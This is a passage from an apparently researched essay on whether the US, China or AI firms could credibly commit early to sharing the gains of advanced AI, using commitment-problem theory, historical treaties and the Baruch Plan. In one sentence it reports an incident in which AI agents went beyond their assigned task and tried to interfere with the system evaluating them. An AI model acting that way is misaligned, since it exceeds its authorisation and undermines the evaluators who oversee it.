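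*A Spatial Analysis of Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention* (2013) extended the data to more than 600 roll calls. Blackman (2011), in *Analyzing the Delegate Voting at the Constitutional Convention*, quotes a working paper that tried to explain where delegates stood overall. Owning slaves, owning private securities, political experience, and whether a delegate's state had met its obligations to the old federal government all made a difference. Owning public securities, which Beard had heavily emphasized, made no significant difference.

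Delegates seem to have been most self-interested when they could see how a rule would affect them. Sobel (2004), reviewing McGuire's book *To Form a More Perfect Union*, reports that personal interests influenced the constitution's specific content more than its overall design. Brennan and Buchanan's theory about general rules predicts this. The historian Merrill Jensen, whom McGuire and Ohsfeldt quote, thought the most bitter fight of the convention was over export duties, slavery and navigation acts, when northerners and southerners both threatened to walk out. Uncertainty did not protect the enslaved people whose future was at issue, because no delegate could end up in their position.

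Sobel infers that no real constitution can satisfy the veil of ignorance. That is true of Rawls's complete veil, but McGuire claimed only that personal interests influenced delegates at the margin, alongside political philosophy and many other factors. His findings are consistent with a partial veil having improved the general rules.

### Why people write constitutions in crises

Dafoe wants institutions built while little seems to be at stake, but Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, observed that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis or some other exceptional event. His European and North American examples include revolutions, defeats in war, the collapse of regimes and the founding of new states. France adopted its 1958 constitution under the threat of a military rebellion. The clearest exception is Sweden's 1974 constitution, written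 in undramatic circumstances after almost two decades of work.

A crisis leaves little time for calm deliberation, but it can make the people writing the rules less sure of their own positions. When a dictatorship collapses, new parties may have no idea how they will do in the first free election, which gives them more reason than usual to care how the rules treat losers. Defeat in war tends to make positions clearer. When Japan, Germany and Italy wrote their constitutions after 1945, the Allies supervised the process and already knew they had won.

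Elster's account of the 1787 Constitutional Convention suggests a more awkward problem for Dafoe: people need a reason to start negotiating. The American economy was prosperous, but many Americans believed that bad government was already doing it serious harm. Elster thinks these beliefs explain the convention better than the facts do. If parties come together only when they sense danger, there may be nobody to negotiate with while the stakes seem low.

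People probably choose somewhat fairer rules when they do not know their own position, at least when they are choosing general rules and think about fairness at all. Whether the effect lasts is much less clear. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments in which keeping to the rule cost people at most a few dollars, and even then some of them abandoned it.

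## Why would the winner keep a promise made early?

In the deal that Forethought's Fin Moorhouse modelled, the winner would have to give up 5,000 of the 10,000 units it could otherwise take, far more than keeping to the rule required in those experiments. Its rival would be too weak to make it hand them over. Both governments could sign such a promise sincerely, but the winner would still have a strong reason to break it.

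Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today isn't the best plan to carry out later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a simple example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for dams there. But people realize that once enough houses are standing, the government will want to protect them, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would have served the government better than the freedom to choose the best policy at each moment.

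A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit everyone now but one party will later gain by breaking it, and the others know this. For example, if China expects a victorious US to keep everything, it has no reason to offer anything real in return for an American promise to share. Parties who foresee that an agreement would not survive may therefore never adopt it.

### When power shifts too fast

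Fearon used commitment problems to explain why states sometimes fight wars to stop a rival from growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the declining state may attack while it still can. Some historians think Germany's fear of a stronger Russia did much to cause the First World War. Russia had no way to commit to staying within its existing sphere of influence.

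In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power is about to grow by more than the surplus, which here is what the war would destroy.

Suppose two states dispute a territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 per cent of the territory to each. If the first state's chance is about to rise to 80 per cent, it will soon be able to insist on 64 per cent of the territory. That would leave its neighbour with 36 per cent, so the neighbour does better by attacking now. If the first state's chance will rise only to 70 per cent, it can insist on 56 per cent, the neighbour keeps 44, and the two stay at peace.

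For patient states that value every unit equally, Powell's condition for war comes down to

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. A decisive strategic advantage is about as large a shift as there could be. If a rival's chance is about to jump from 50 per cent to 100, the condition holds unless fighting would destroy at least a third of what is at stake. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than that, but sabotaging a few data centres might destroy much less. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this case and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

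Powell found the same mechanism where states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground. A state might surrender one hill if it could be sure that its rival wouldn't use it to demand the next. Building on an earlier model by Fearon, Powell showed that the two states can still avoid war if each concession shifts the balance of power only a little, though large shifts risk war.

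### Why nobody can buy the winner off

If sharing is better for everyone, the loser might try to pay the winner to share. Under Ronald Coase's theorem, parties who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights. By the same reasoning, citizens could pay a ruinous dictator to step down, and both sides would gain.

Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why a deal in which citizens pay a dictator to give up power seldom works. If they pay him while he still has power, he can take the money and carry on as before. If he gives up power first, they no longer have any reason to pay him. The courts can't enforce the contract against him while he controls them. The loser of a race for AI would be in an even weaker position than the citizens, because the winner could seize whatever it offered.

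Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Players did better overall when they had more ways to commit themselves, as the theory predicts, but only large improvements in their ability to commit made a significant difference. This suggests that slightly tightening the wording of an early agreement may do little to strengthen it. Players with little ability to commit also cooperated more than the model predicted. People do keep some promises that they could profitably break, though no laboratory prize comes close to the one in Moorhouse's example.

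### How much risk would deter a winner?

Moorhouse doesn't calculate how strong enforcement would have to be, but we can estimate it roughly from his figures. Suppose the winner has promised to keep only 5,000 units but could take all 10,000. If it breaks its promise, the attempt fails with probability q, leaving the winner with 1 unit.

With logarithmic utility, keeping the promise is worth 3.70, the base-10 logarithm of 5,000. Breaking it is worth 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or 4(1 − q) on average. The winner does at least as well by keeping its promise when

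4(1 − q) ≤ 3.70

which means q must be at least 0.075. A 7.5 per cent risk of losing everything is enough. If the winner values every unit equally, the risk has to be about 50 per cent. The same calculation for other promises gives:

| Share the winner promised to keep | Risk needed with logarithmic utility | Risk needed if it values every unit equally |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 50% |
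| 10% | 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |

The risk aversion that makes an early agreement attractive also makes it easier to enforce. Before the race, a cautious government prefers a guaranteed 5,000 units to a gamble on 10,000. Afterwards, for much the same reason, it prefers keeping its guaranteed share to gambling that it can get away with cheating.

This helps only if the punishment is severe. If a failed breach left the winner with 1,000 units instead of 1, the risk needed to deter it would rise from 7.5 to 30 per cent. If the winner only had to hand over the 5,000 units it already owed, no risk short of certainty would deter it, because it would lose nothing by trying.

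Keeping the promise must also be safe for the winner. If the winner sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival would use its share to destroy the winner, the risk of punishment needed to deter a breach rises to about 12 per cent. Caution works against the agreement here, because a government that fears losing everything will fear betrayal as well as punishment.

The larger difficulty is finding anyone who could impose the risk. For a state with a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of failure may be close to zero, so even an extremely cautious winner would have little to fear. Deterrence can work only while the leader's advantage is incomplete. The winner of a desperate race may also not be cautious, since it may have won by taking risks that others refused.

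### Agreements that enforce themselves

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party has reason to keep without an outside enforcer. Most such agreements rely on the parties needing each other again. Suppose two states each receive 5 units of income a year under a deal. A state that cheats gets 10 units in the first year, but the other then retaliates, leaving it with 1 unit a year from then on. It gains by cheating only if it values next year's income at less than about 56 per cent of this year's, so even fairly impatient states will cooperate.

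That result holds only if the victim notices the breach and can still respond. If cheating once brings the cheat 10 units every year forever, cheating is worthwhile no matter how patient the cheat is.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains democracy in a similar way. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), he argued that parties accept defeat because they have a reasonable chance of winning later and would risk that chance by rebelling. He later observed, in *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005), that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. His explanation resembles the deterrence calculation, in that people who are already well off would gain too little from seizing more income to risk ending up under someone else's dictatorship. This is encouraging if the future is very rich, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a winner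 that expects never to face another contest.

When a breach has many victims, they also have to act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both groups resist when he violates anyone's rights, he loses power, so he has reason to respect their rights. But resistance hurts those who take part, and it fails if only one group resists. A ruler can therefore rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. The groups may also disagree about what their rights are, so that neither can be sure the other will resist.

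A written rule helps everyone agree on which acts to treat as violations. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, call such rules focal points, and their main example is the clause in the US constitution that requires the government to pay for property it takes. It is much harder for potential enforcers to agree on what would violate a vague promise to use AI for the benefit of humanity. If a deal includes only two powers, other states also have no stake in defending the loser's share. Including them would make the terms harder to negotiate but give more parties a reason to resist a breach.

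Giving parties the right to enforce a promise isn't enough to make a ruler keep it. In June 1215, Magna Carta authorised twenty-five barons to seize King John's castles if he broke its terms. By the end of August the pope had annulled the charter at John's request, and England was soon at war. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* treats this as a common problem with rulers' promises, although later versions of the charter eventually constrained the Crown.

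England's settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 was backed by stronger incentives. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that it was designed to secure property and end confiscation by the government. Once Parliament controlled the public finances, lenders had more reason to expect repayment, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. War with France accounts for much of the demand for loans, but the government still needed willing lenders. The Crown kept its word to people whose money it would need again and whose political class had removed two kings in forty years. A winner with overwhelming power might have neither of these reasons to keep a promise.

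### Low stakes by design

Dafoe treated low stakes as a temporary stage, but Weingast's later work suggests that a constitution can also create them by limiting how much anyone can lose in a single contest.

Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* that every successful constitution limits what election winners can take from the losers. A powerful group that expects to lose its property or safety when its opponents take office has a reason to support a coup. If the constitution stops the winner from taking these away, the group can accept losing an election. But majorities then get less of what they vote for, because the rules reassure a powerful minority by blocking the majority.

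The main historical case in Weingast's unfinished manuscript *Institutions and Political Commitment* (2002) is slavery in the United States. The framers wrote several protections for slaveholders into the Constitution, but Weingast thinks these weren't enough to reassure slaveholders without an informal rule that kept the numbers of free and slave states in balance. Congress followed this rule from 1796 until 1850, which gave the South a veto in the Senate.

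By the 1850s immigration had made the North much larger, and slavery was no longer economically viable in the West, so Congress failed to extend the balance. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not bind the next president, and slaveholders had lost the veto that would have made his promise credible. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded after his election. If Weingast is right, the limit kept the peace for about sixty years and failed when the balance of power that supported it changed.

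It also kept the peace in a way that harmed enslaved people. A rule that limits the stakes for everyone able to wreck the constitution may do nothing for those who can't, or may protect the freedom of the powerful to harm them. So stability alone is a poor reason to approve of such a rule.

In a deal over AI, the parties could limit the stakes by guaranteeing each side a modest share and leaving the rest to competition. In Moorhouse's example, a guaranteed tenth would leave the loser with 1,000 units. With logarithmic utility, that is worth three-quarters as much to the loser as owning everything, and the winner would break its promise only if doing so carried less than about a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. An equal split would give the loser more, but the risk needed to keep the winner to its promise would be over six times as high. Two governments that doubted they could enforce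 an equal split might do better to agree on a smaller guarantee that they could enforce.

### Could AI help to enforce a treaty?

A guarantee still has to be enforceable. Moorhouse considers several ways two powers could enforce an agreement, some of which depend on AI that doesn't yet exist.

The most familiar is balanced growth, in which the two powers would expand in proportion, watch each other, and retaliate if either grew too fast. This replaces one large temptation to break the agreement with many small ones, which should make it easier to keep under both Powell's condition and the theory of repeated dealings. Cold War arms control worked partly on this principle. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals that each side could check by satellite or inspection, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither side could attack without fearing retaliation.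 Moorhouse suggests that rivals in AI might likewise agree that each will keep a way to disable the other's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Satellites can easily count missile silos, but a better algorithm is harder to detect. Moorhouse worries that one side could secretly build the technology it needed to break away. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and proposes making cheating detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is rational. By the calculation above, inspectors might need to catch only one cheater in thirteen, provided they caught it in time and its rival could still inflict a ruinous loss. But a state with a secret lead might escape that loss even after its rival found out.

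Secrecy can also endanger a state that is keeping its word. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state that can't see a rival's military investments may attack on suspicion. Their example is Iraq, which was invaded in 2003 and turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. An agreement with poor monitoring could therefore collapse even if nobody cheated.

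Each power could also use AI to bind itself. It might authorize a system to retaliate proportionately against breaches, even when its leaders would rather let them pass. Or it might install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the terms. Either system would remove a later choice, as a ban on building does for the government with the flood plain. But each side would have to confirm that the other's system worked as described and had no hidden override, so monitoring would still be a problem. Computer programs that can read one another's code might reach agreements that people can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has yet found a practical use for this.

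Hammond and colleagues' more basic objection is that the power to make binding commitments is "dual-use". A government that can bind itself to share can also bind itself to attack unless its neighbour gives in. A criminal who holds someone's data hostage can extort more if the victim is certain that paying will bring the data back. If several parties can make irrevocable threats, each may hurry to make its own first, and the threats may be incompatible.

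Binding commitments can also go wrong by accident. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to ensure a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. A false alarm in such a system could be catastrophic, and leaving people in charge doesn't fully protect against errors. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Hammond and colleagues want people to remain involved in high-stakes decisions, but recognise that some commitments may be credible only if nobody can intervene. Governments would have to choose how much credibility to give up for safety.

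Moorhouse's third option is an enforcer that the powers build together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems bound to the treaty's terms. Historically, if a world police force had been strong enough to enforce a treaty against a great power, anyone able to capture it would have been strongly tempted to do so. Moorhouse thinks AI might change this, because the powers could in principle jointly design systems whose motives are tamper-proof and easy to verify.

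That is the weakest part of his case. An enforcer able to defeat either power would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage, so both powers would have to trust it with everything they had been afraid to trust each other with. There is little sign yet that engineers can assure them it would deserve that trust. Wagman describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Even an incorruptible enforcer would need electricity, chips and repairs, so its suppliers would have leverage over it.

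The powers could instead merge some functions until neither could easily do without the other. Moorhouse gives the example of the European Union, whose early members gradually combined their trade policy and competition rules, partly to make conflict harder to imagine. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) propose that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly, which would also remove much of the race between them. A joint project might be harder for one side to capture than a separate army, since each side would have its own people in the project. But states can leave a union, as Britain did in 2020, and a partner that had copied the technology might lose little by leaving.

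Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, though he is "more hopeful than not", and he expects some combination of methods to do better than any one alone. He also recognises that leaders may find the most promising tools too strange to rely on. Timing is a further problem, because governments will find it easiest to agree while their prospects are still uncertain, which is when AI enforcement is least developed and tested. If they wait for the tools to mature, one of them may already be too far ahead to want a deal. They could reduce this problem by building and testing ways to monitor each other before settling who gets what, since they can learn whether an inspection works without first agreeing on their shares.

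## What could convince a powerful actor that a long-term plan serves its interests?

Two powers could start testing inspections before they settle who gets what, but whichever is ahead can refuse to do either, as can a dominant firm or a ruling elite. Dafoe thought that anyone designing a strong international AI agency would have to take great care to assure such actors. Assuring an actor means giving it good grounds to believe that a plan serves its interests and that nobody will turn the plan against it.

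If an international inspectorate asks the leading AI firm to open its data centres, the directors will compare joining with their best alternative, which may be to carry on as before. They will wonder whether the inspectors might pass their secrets to a competitor, or find violations whenever the firm wins a large contract. They will want evidence that rivals are letting the inspectors in too. They will also ask who can change the terms later, because both the firm and the inspectorate may have new leaders in ten years. A generous offer makes joining look better than the alternative, but it does little to address the other concerns.

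AI firms are among the powerful actors because governments depend on them. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The leading laboratories understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a government would need their help to write a workable agreement.

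### Why a winner might restrain itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what states do after winning a major war. The newly powerful leading state can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit every state, including itself. Building institutions means giving up some freedom of action. In return, weaker states cooperate more willingly, and rules that suit the leader may last after its power has peaked.

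A simple example shows when that trade is worth making. Suppose states divide 100 units of income each year. The leading state could take 80 by force and spend 10 on coercion, keeping 70, but after ten years its rivals would catch up and it would get only 30 a year. Over thirty years it would receive 1,300 units. An institution that gave it 60 units a year throughout would bring it 1,800, so it would gain more from restraint than from force.

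If the leader's dominance would last, thirty years of coercion would bring in 2,100 units, and the leader would prefer the institution only if coercion used up more than 20 units a year. The leader also has to believe that the others will keep to the rules once its power declines. If they abandoned the institution after ten years, the leader would end up with 1,200 units, less than it could have taken by force.

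Ikenberry's main case is the settlement after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. It tried to bind other countries while keeping as much freedom as possible for itself, but it accepted some limits. European governments feared that the US would dominate or abandon them, and the institutions made both less likely. Ikenberry thinks democracy made American promises more believable, because foreign governments could see how Washington made decisions and could lobby to change them.

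Earlier attempts had gone less well. After 1815, a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly, Ikenberry argues, because undemocratic states could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia's foreign policy was too personal and eccentric for anyone to rely on. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, but conflicts among the allies and President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness helped wreck it.

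Ikenberry expects institutions to be more attractive when the winner is further ahead, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. But the leading states he studied still needed other countries' cooperation and could expect to decline eventually. A country that gained a decisive strategic advantage through AI might face neither condition, so his argument may not apply to it. The settlements he studied also came after everyone knew who had won, so they are evidence that winners sometimes restrain themselves, but not that drafting the rules earlier would have helped.

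Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that the postwar institutions did much. Mearsheimer (1994) argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that powerful states create institutions to keep or increase their share of power, and that institutions have little influence on what states do. He regarded NATO as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and thought the balance of power between the two superpowers had kept Europe stable. Ruggie (1995) replied that American policymakers after 1945 also had institutional aims, and pursued them over the objections of realists at the time.

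The Cold War makes this hard to settle, since fear of the Soviet Union gave the allies another reason to cooperate. Ikenberry therefore emphasises that the alliance survived the Soviet collapse. Mearsheimer had predicted that NATO would have to disappear or reconstitute itself. It took on new members and new missions, which loosely fits the prediction that it would reconstitute itself, so the outcome gives little support to either side. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but remained sceptical of his claims for binding institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization. Sceptics later gained some support when the US blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals panel, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases.

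### A small share of a very large total

A powerful actor that doesn't expect to decline may still share its wealth if doing so costs it almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues argue that sudden, enormous wealth would make this possible. In their example, the world is about 75 times as rich as in 2017, and 5 per cent of its output could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year.

In 2017 the scheme would have cost almost four times world output. Growing 75 times richer, or about 50 times if one allows for lower prices in poorer countries, takes about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings would take about 210 years at that pace. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, thinks an economy run by machine minds could double every year or even every month.

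The share needed falls quickly as output grows. The table starts from 2017 output at market exchange rates and holds population constant.

| Doublings of world output | Share needed for $40,000 each | Time at the past century's pace | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375% | – | – |
| 3 | 47% | 105 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 5.9% | 210 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 0.37% | 350 years | 10 years |

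Bostrom and colleagues note that 5 per cent is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans were giving. The comparison with governments is less hopeful, because the main donor countries gave about 0.3 per cent of national income in foreign aid in 2017. At that rate, the scheme would need slightly more than ten doublings.

The same reasoning applies to any goal that a limited amount of resources can satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a great deal about cheap meat and very slightly about animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming. As it gets richer, the cost of a ban shrinks relative to everything else, until her slight concern is enough for her to impose one. If she didn't care about animals at all, she never would. They conclude that in a very rich future, whether any of the powerful end up with no generosity at all matters more than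 how generous they are on average. They call the minimum generosity needed "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that the prospect of abundance is a reason to cooperate before it arrives. As the possible gains grow, he reasoned, a share of them becomes worth almost as much as the whole, while fighting puts all of them at risk. He coined the name Paretotopia for a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present, after the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

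Suppose two countries have 10 units each and the logarithmic utility of Moorhouse's model. By cooperating, they could raise their combined total to 30 and share it equally. One of them could instead try to seize all 30, but would be left with 10 if it failed. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 37 per cent. If cooperation would raise the total to 20,000, the chance would have to be above 91 per cent. Abundance does much less to restrain a country that values every unit equally, because the same growth raises its threshold only from 25 to 50 per cent.

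Dafoe also wanted a simple, appealing picture of what everyone could gain by cooperating. He had not settled on one, and a footnote to the passage reads only "Paretotopia?"

### When only a larger share will do

If 5 per cent of world output could fund a $40,000 basic income for everyone, average income would be about $800,000. Someone living on the basic income would be comfortable by today's standards but would have a twentieth of the average income. A person might tolerate that gap, but it could be dangerous for a state, since a rival with twenty times its resources could probably conquer it.

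Mearsheimer argues that a state can never be certain what another intends, and that no higher authority will rescue it. It therefore has to consider who would gain more from an agreement as well as how much it would gain itself. In his view, states care more about doing at least as well as the other side than about getting as much as they can.

A powerful actor might accept a plan that divides the gains so that the balance of power stays the same. Mearsheimer accepts that states can reach such agreements if they can also deal with cheating, and he cites Cold War arms control as an example. Fearon similarly holds that fear of coercion blocks a bargain only when no division of the gains preserves the balance. Preserving it may be difficult with AI, though, because a small lead in research could become a large one before anyone can adjust the shares.

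Relative gains should also matter less when there are several rivals of similar strength, because a state that turns down a good deal to hold one rival back will lose ground to the rest. But Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. With only two serious competitors, any relative gain for one is a relative loss for the other. In May 2025 the US had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

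Dafoe replies that squabbling over relative gains is foolish if it makes safe development less likely. A state that cares only about surviving should agree if it thinks the race is a greater danger than its rival is. Mearsheimer's states might think the rival is the greater danger, and a government that thinks so isn't necessarily irrational.

None of these answers helps with leaders who want to rank above others for its own sake, or whose position depends on other people staying poor. An elite that rules because it controls jobs, food and housing could become much richer under a plan that made everyone independent of it, but then lose office. It would want guarantees of its property and personal safety before it agreed, and its opponents might find those guarantees repugnant.

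### The price of consent

Powerful states have usually asked for control over decisions as well as a share of the benefits. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its substantive decisions, which gives each strong assurance that the Council won't act against it. All five must also ratify any amendment to the Charter, so their later governments can't lose the veto without agreeing to it.

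Smaller countries objected to the veto at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in 1945. The American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up a draft as he said it. The smaller countries gave way, and the US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations a generation earlier, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

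The drawback of the veto is that the Security Council can't restrain the states most able to do harm. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. An AI treaty with the same rule would do little in the case that worries Dafoe most, because the winner could veto any attempt to hold it to its promises.

The IMF gives its members votes roughly in proportion to their economic weight. The US has about 16.5 per cent, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone but needs other members' votes to pass anything. In principle, weighted votes can follow changes in power, which the Security Council's permanent seats can't. In practice, the leading member has a say in how much power it loses. When the American share was falling towards 20 per cent in the 1970s, members raised the majority needed to amend the Fund's rules from 80 to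 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto. In 2010 they agreed to move about 6 per cent of voting shares towards emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it.

Weighted votes look like the better model for AI, because they let a leading country protect itself without giving it a permanent privilege. The designers would still have to exempt some decisions from any single member's veto, such as whether a member has broken the rules. The first attempt to control atomic weapons failed over such an exemption.

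### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The committee wanted to spread the plants among different countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Dafoe's strongest model of an AI agency is named after this authority.

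President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment. The US, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, so each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the Soviet proposal, states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls.

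Every factor that the AI firm's directors would consider gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse. They could build their own bomb instead, since Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort and spies had supplied his scientists with American designs. They expected the US and its friends to outvote them in the new authority, which would have had power over Soviet industry because it would have decided where to put reactors. Without the veto, they could not have stopped it from punishing them. Inspectors would have toured a closed country and learned where its military sites were.

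They also had little reason to trust the later stages. The US would have kept its bombs through a transition of uncertain length, and would still have known how to build more after destroying them. A future president or Senate might have backed out. That July, during the talks, the US tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and in August Truman signed a law that forbade sharing atomic secrets even with allies.

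American leaders had fears too. Under Gromyko's sequence, they would have given up their only counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, with no way to check whether Stalin was building a bomb. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet scientists had started up their first reactor five days before the commission's vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949.

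Better-designed stages might not have saved the plan, since Stalin seems to have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. But dividing an agreement into stages can make refusal harder to justify. The two sides could have opened a few mines to inspection in exchange for a halt in bomb production, then taken larger steps, so that neither would have lost much if the other stopped halfway. The plan is also a poor example of building institutions while the stakes are low, because after Hiroshima everyone understood the stakes and knew who was ahead.

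### Buying a share of the winner

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tries to ask powerful actors for little that they would refuse. Under his proposal, one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and anyone in the world could buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The host government, probably the US, would promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo" in a more complete form, and says he isn't strongly convinced that it is best.

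A country could insure itself against losing the race by buying shares in a rival's company, without having to negotiate a treaty. A Chinese investment fund with shares in the leading American company would profit if that company won. Members of the Chinese elite could also invest personally, which would give them a reason to protect the company. American investors would resist any attempt to seize it, because that could threaten their own property.

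Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a national project. An American state project would leave out the about 95.8 per cent of the world's people who are not American. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally, and worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on taxes, charities or their governments under either arrangement.

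He concedes that a stake in an American company is not enough to make rivals abandon their own AI projects. The US could still refuse to sell them its most capable systems, and many actors want status that wealth can't provide. He hopes shares would at least make rivals less desperate. He thinks they might do this better than the promise of abundance, because a worried government can watch a share price rise but may not find galaxies for everyone realistic enough to be comforting.

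*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong, collects several objections, including that the American government may not be able to credibly promise to respect the companies' property. Bostrom answers that investors still buy American bonds, so they must expect the US to honour its financial commitments. But a government can repay its debts reliably and still take over a company whose technology is essential to military supremacy. Segal describes how the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries, which could seize them if the US broke its word. That would help only if losing the centres abroad would hurt the US.

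The writer Wei Dai also objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that punishing people retroactively for following today's incentives might be bad, and that moral blame is a better tool. He would accept higher taxes on their gains, but not taxes close to 100 per cent. A drawback of guaranteeing the property of people who are already ahead is that it also protects whatever they earned by risking everyone else's lives.

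Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project with a monopoly on developing AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The project is meant to end the race and to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It would protect other countries far better than shares would, but the leading country and its companies would have to give up more of what they now have.

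Direct talks between the US and China had not produced a comparable plan by September 2026. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two countries can discuss a shared danger without having to divide any future wealth. But if the gap in computing power was anything like the one Segal reports for 2025, an agreement to stop where they were would require China to accept being far behind for as long as it lasted.

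## Which institutions founded at low stakes have lasted, and why?

In 1959 twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, which is still in force. Seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, three of the claims overlapped, and neither superpower recognised any of them. The treaty let every government keep its position on the claims but not improve it. People who want states to settle questions before they are worth fighting over often cite it. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which set rules for American land that few Americans had yet settled, is another possible example, as are the funds in which Norway and Alaska save oil money.

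### Antarctica before the treaty

American officials in the 1950s thought Antarctica had almost no economic value. According to a draft policy that Boggs circulated in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (1957), it had "little or no present economic value", though new knowledge or technology might make it much more important. President Eisenhower was more sceptical. In January 1956, he doubted that any minerals would repay the cost of extracting them, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1956).

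Not everyone agreed. A news report from the same month, preserved in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, predicted a "land grab" and described vast wealth in minerals and oil. Soviet expeditions had also built stations in the sector Australia claimed, and in 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

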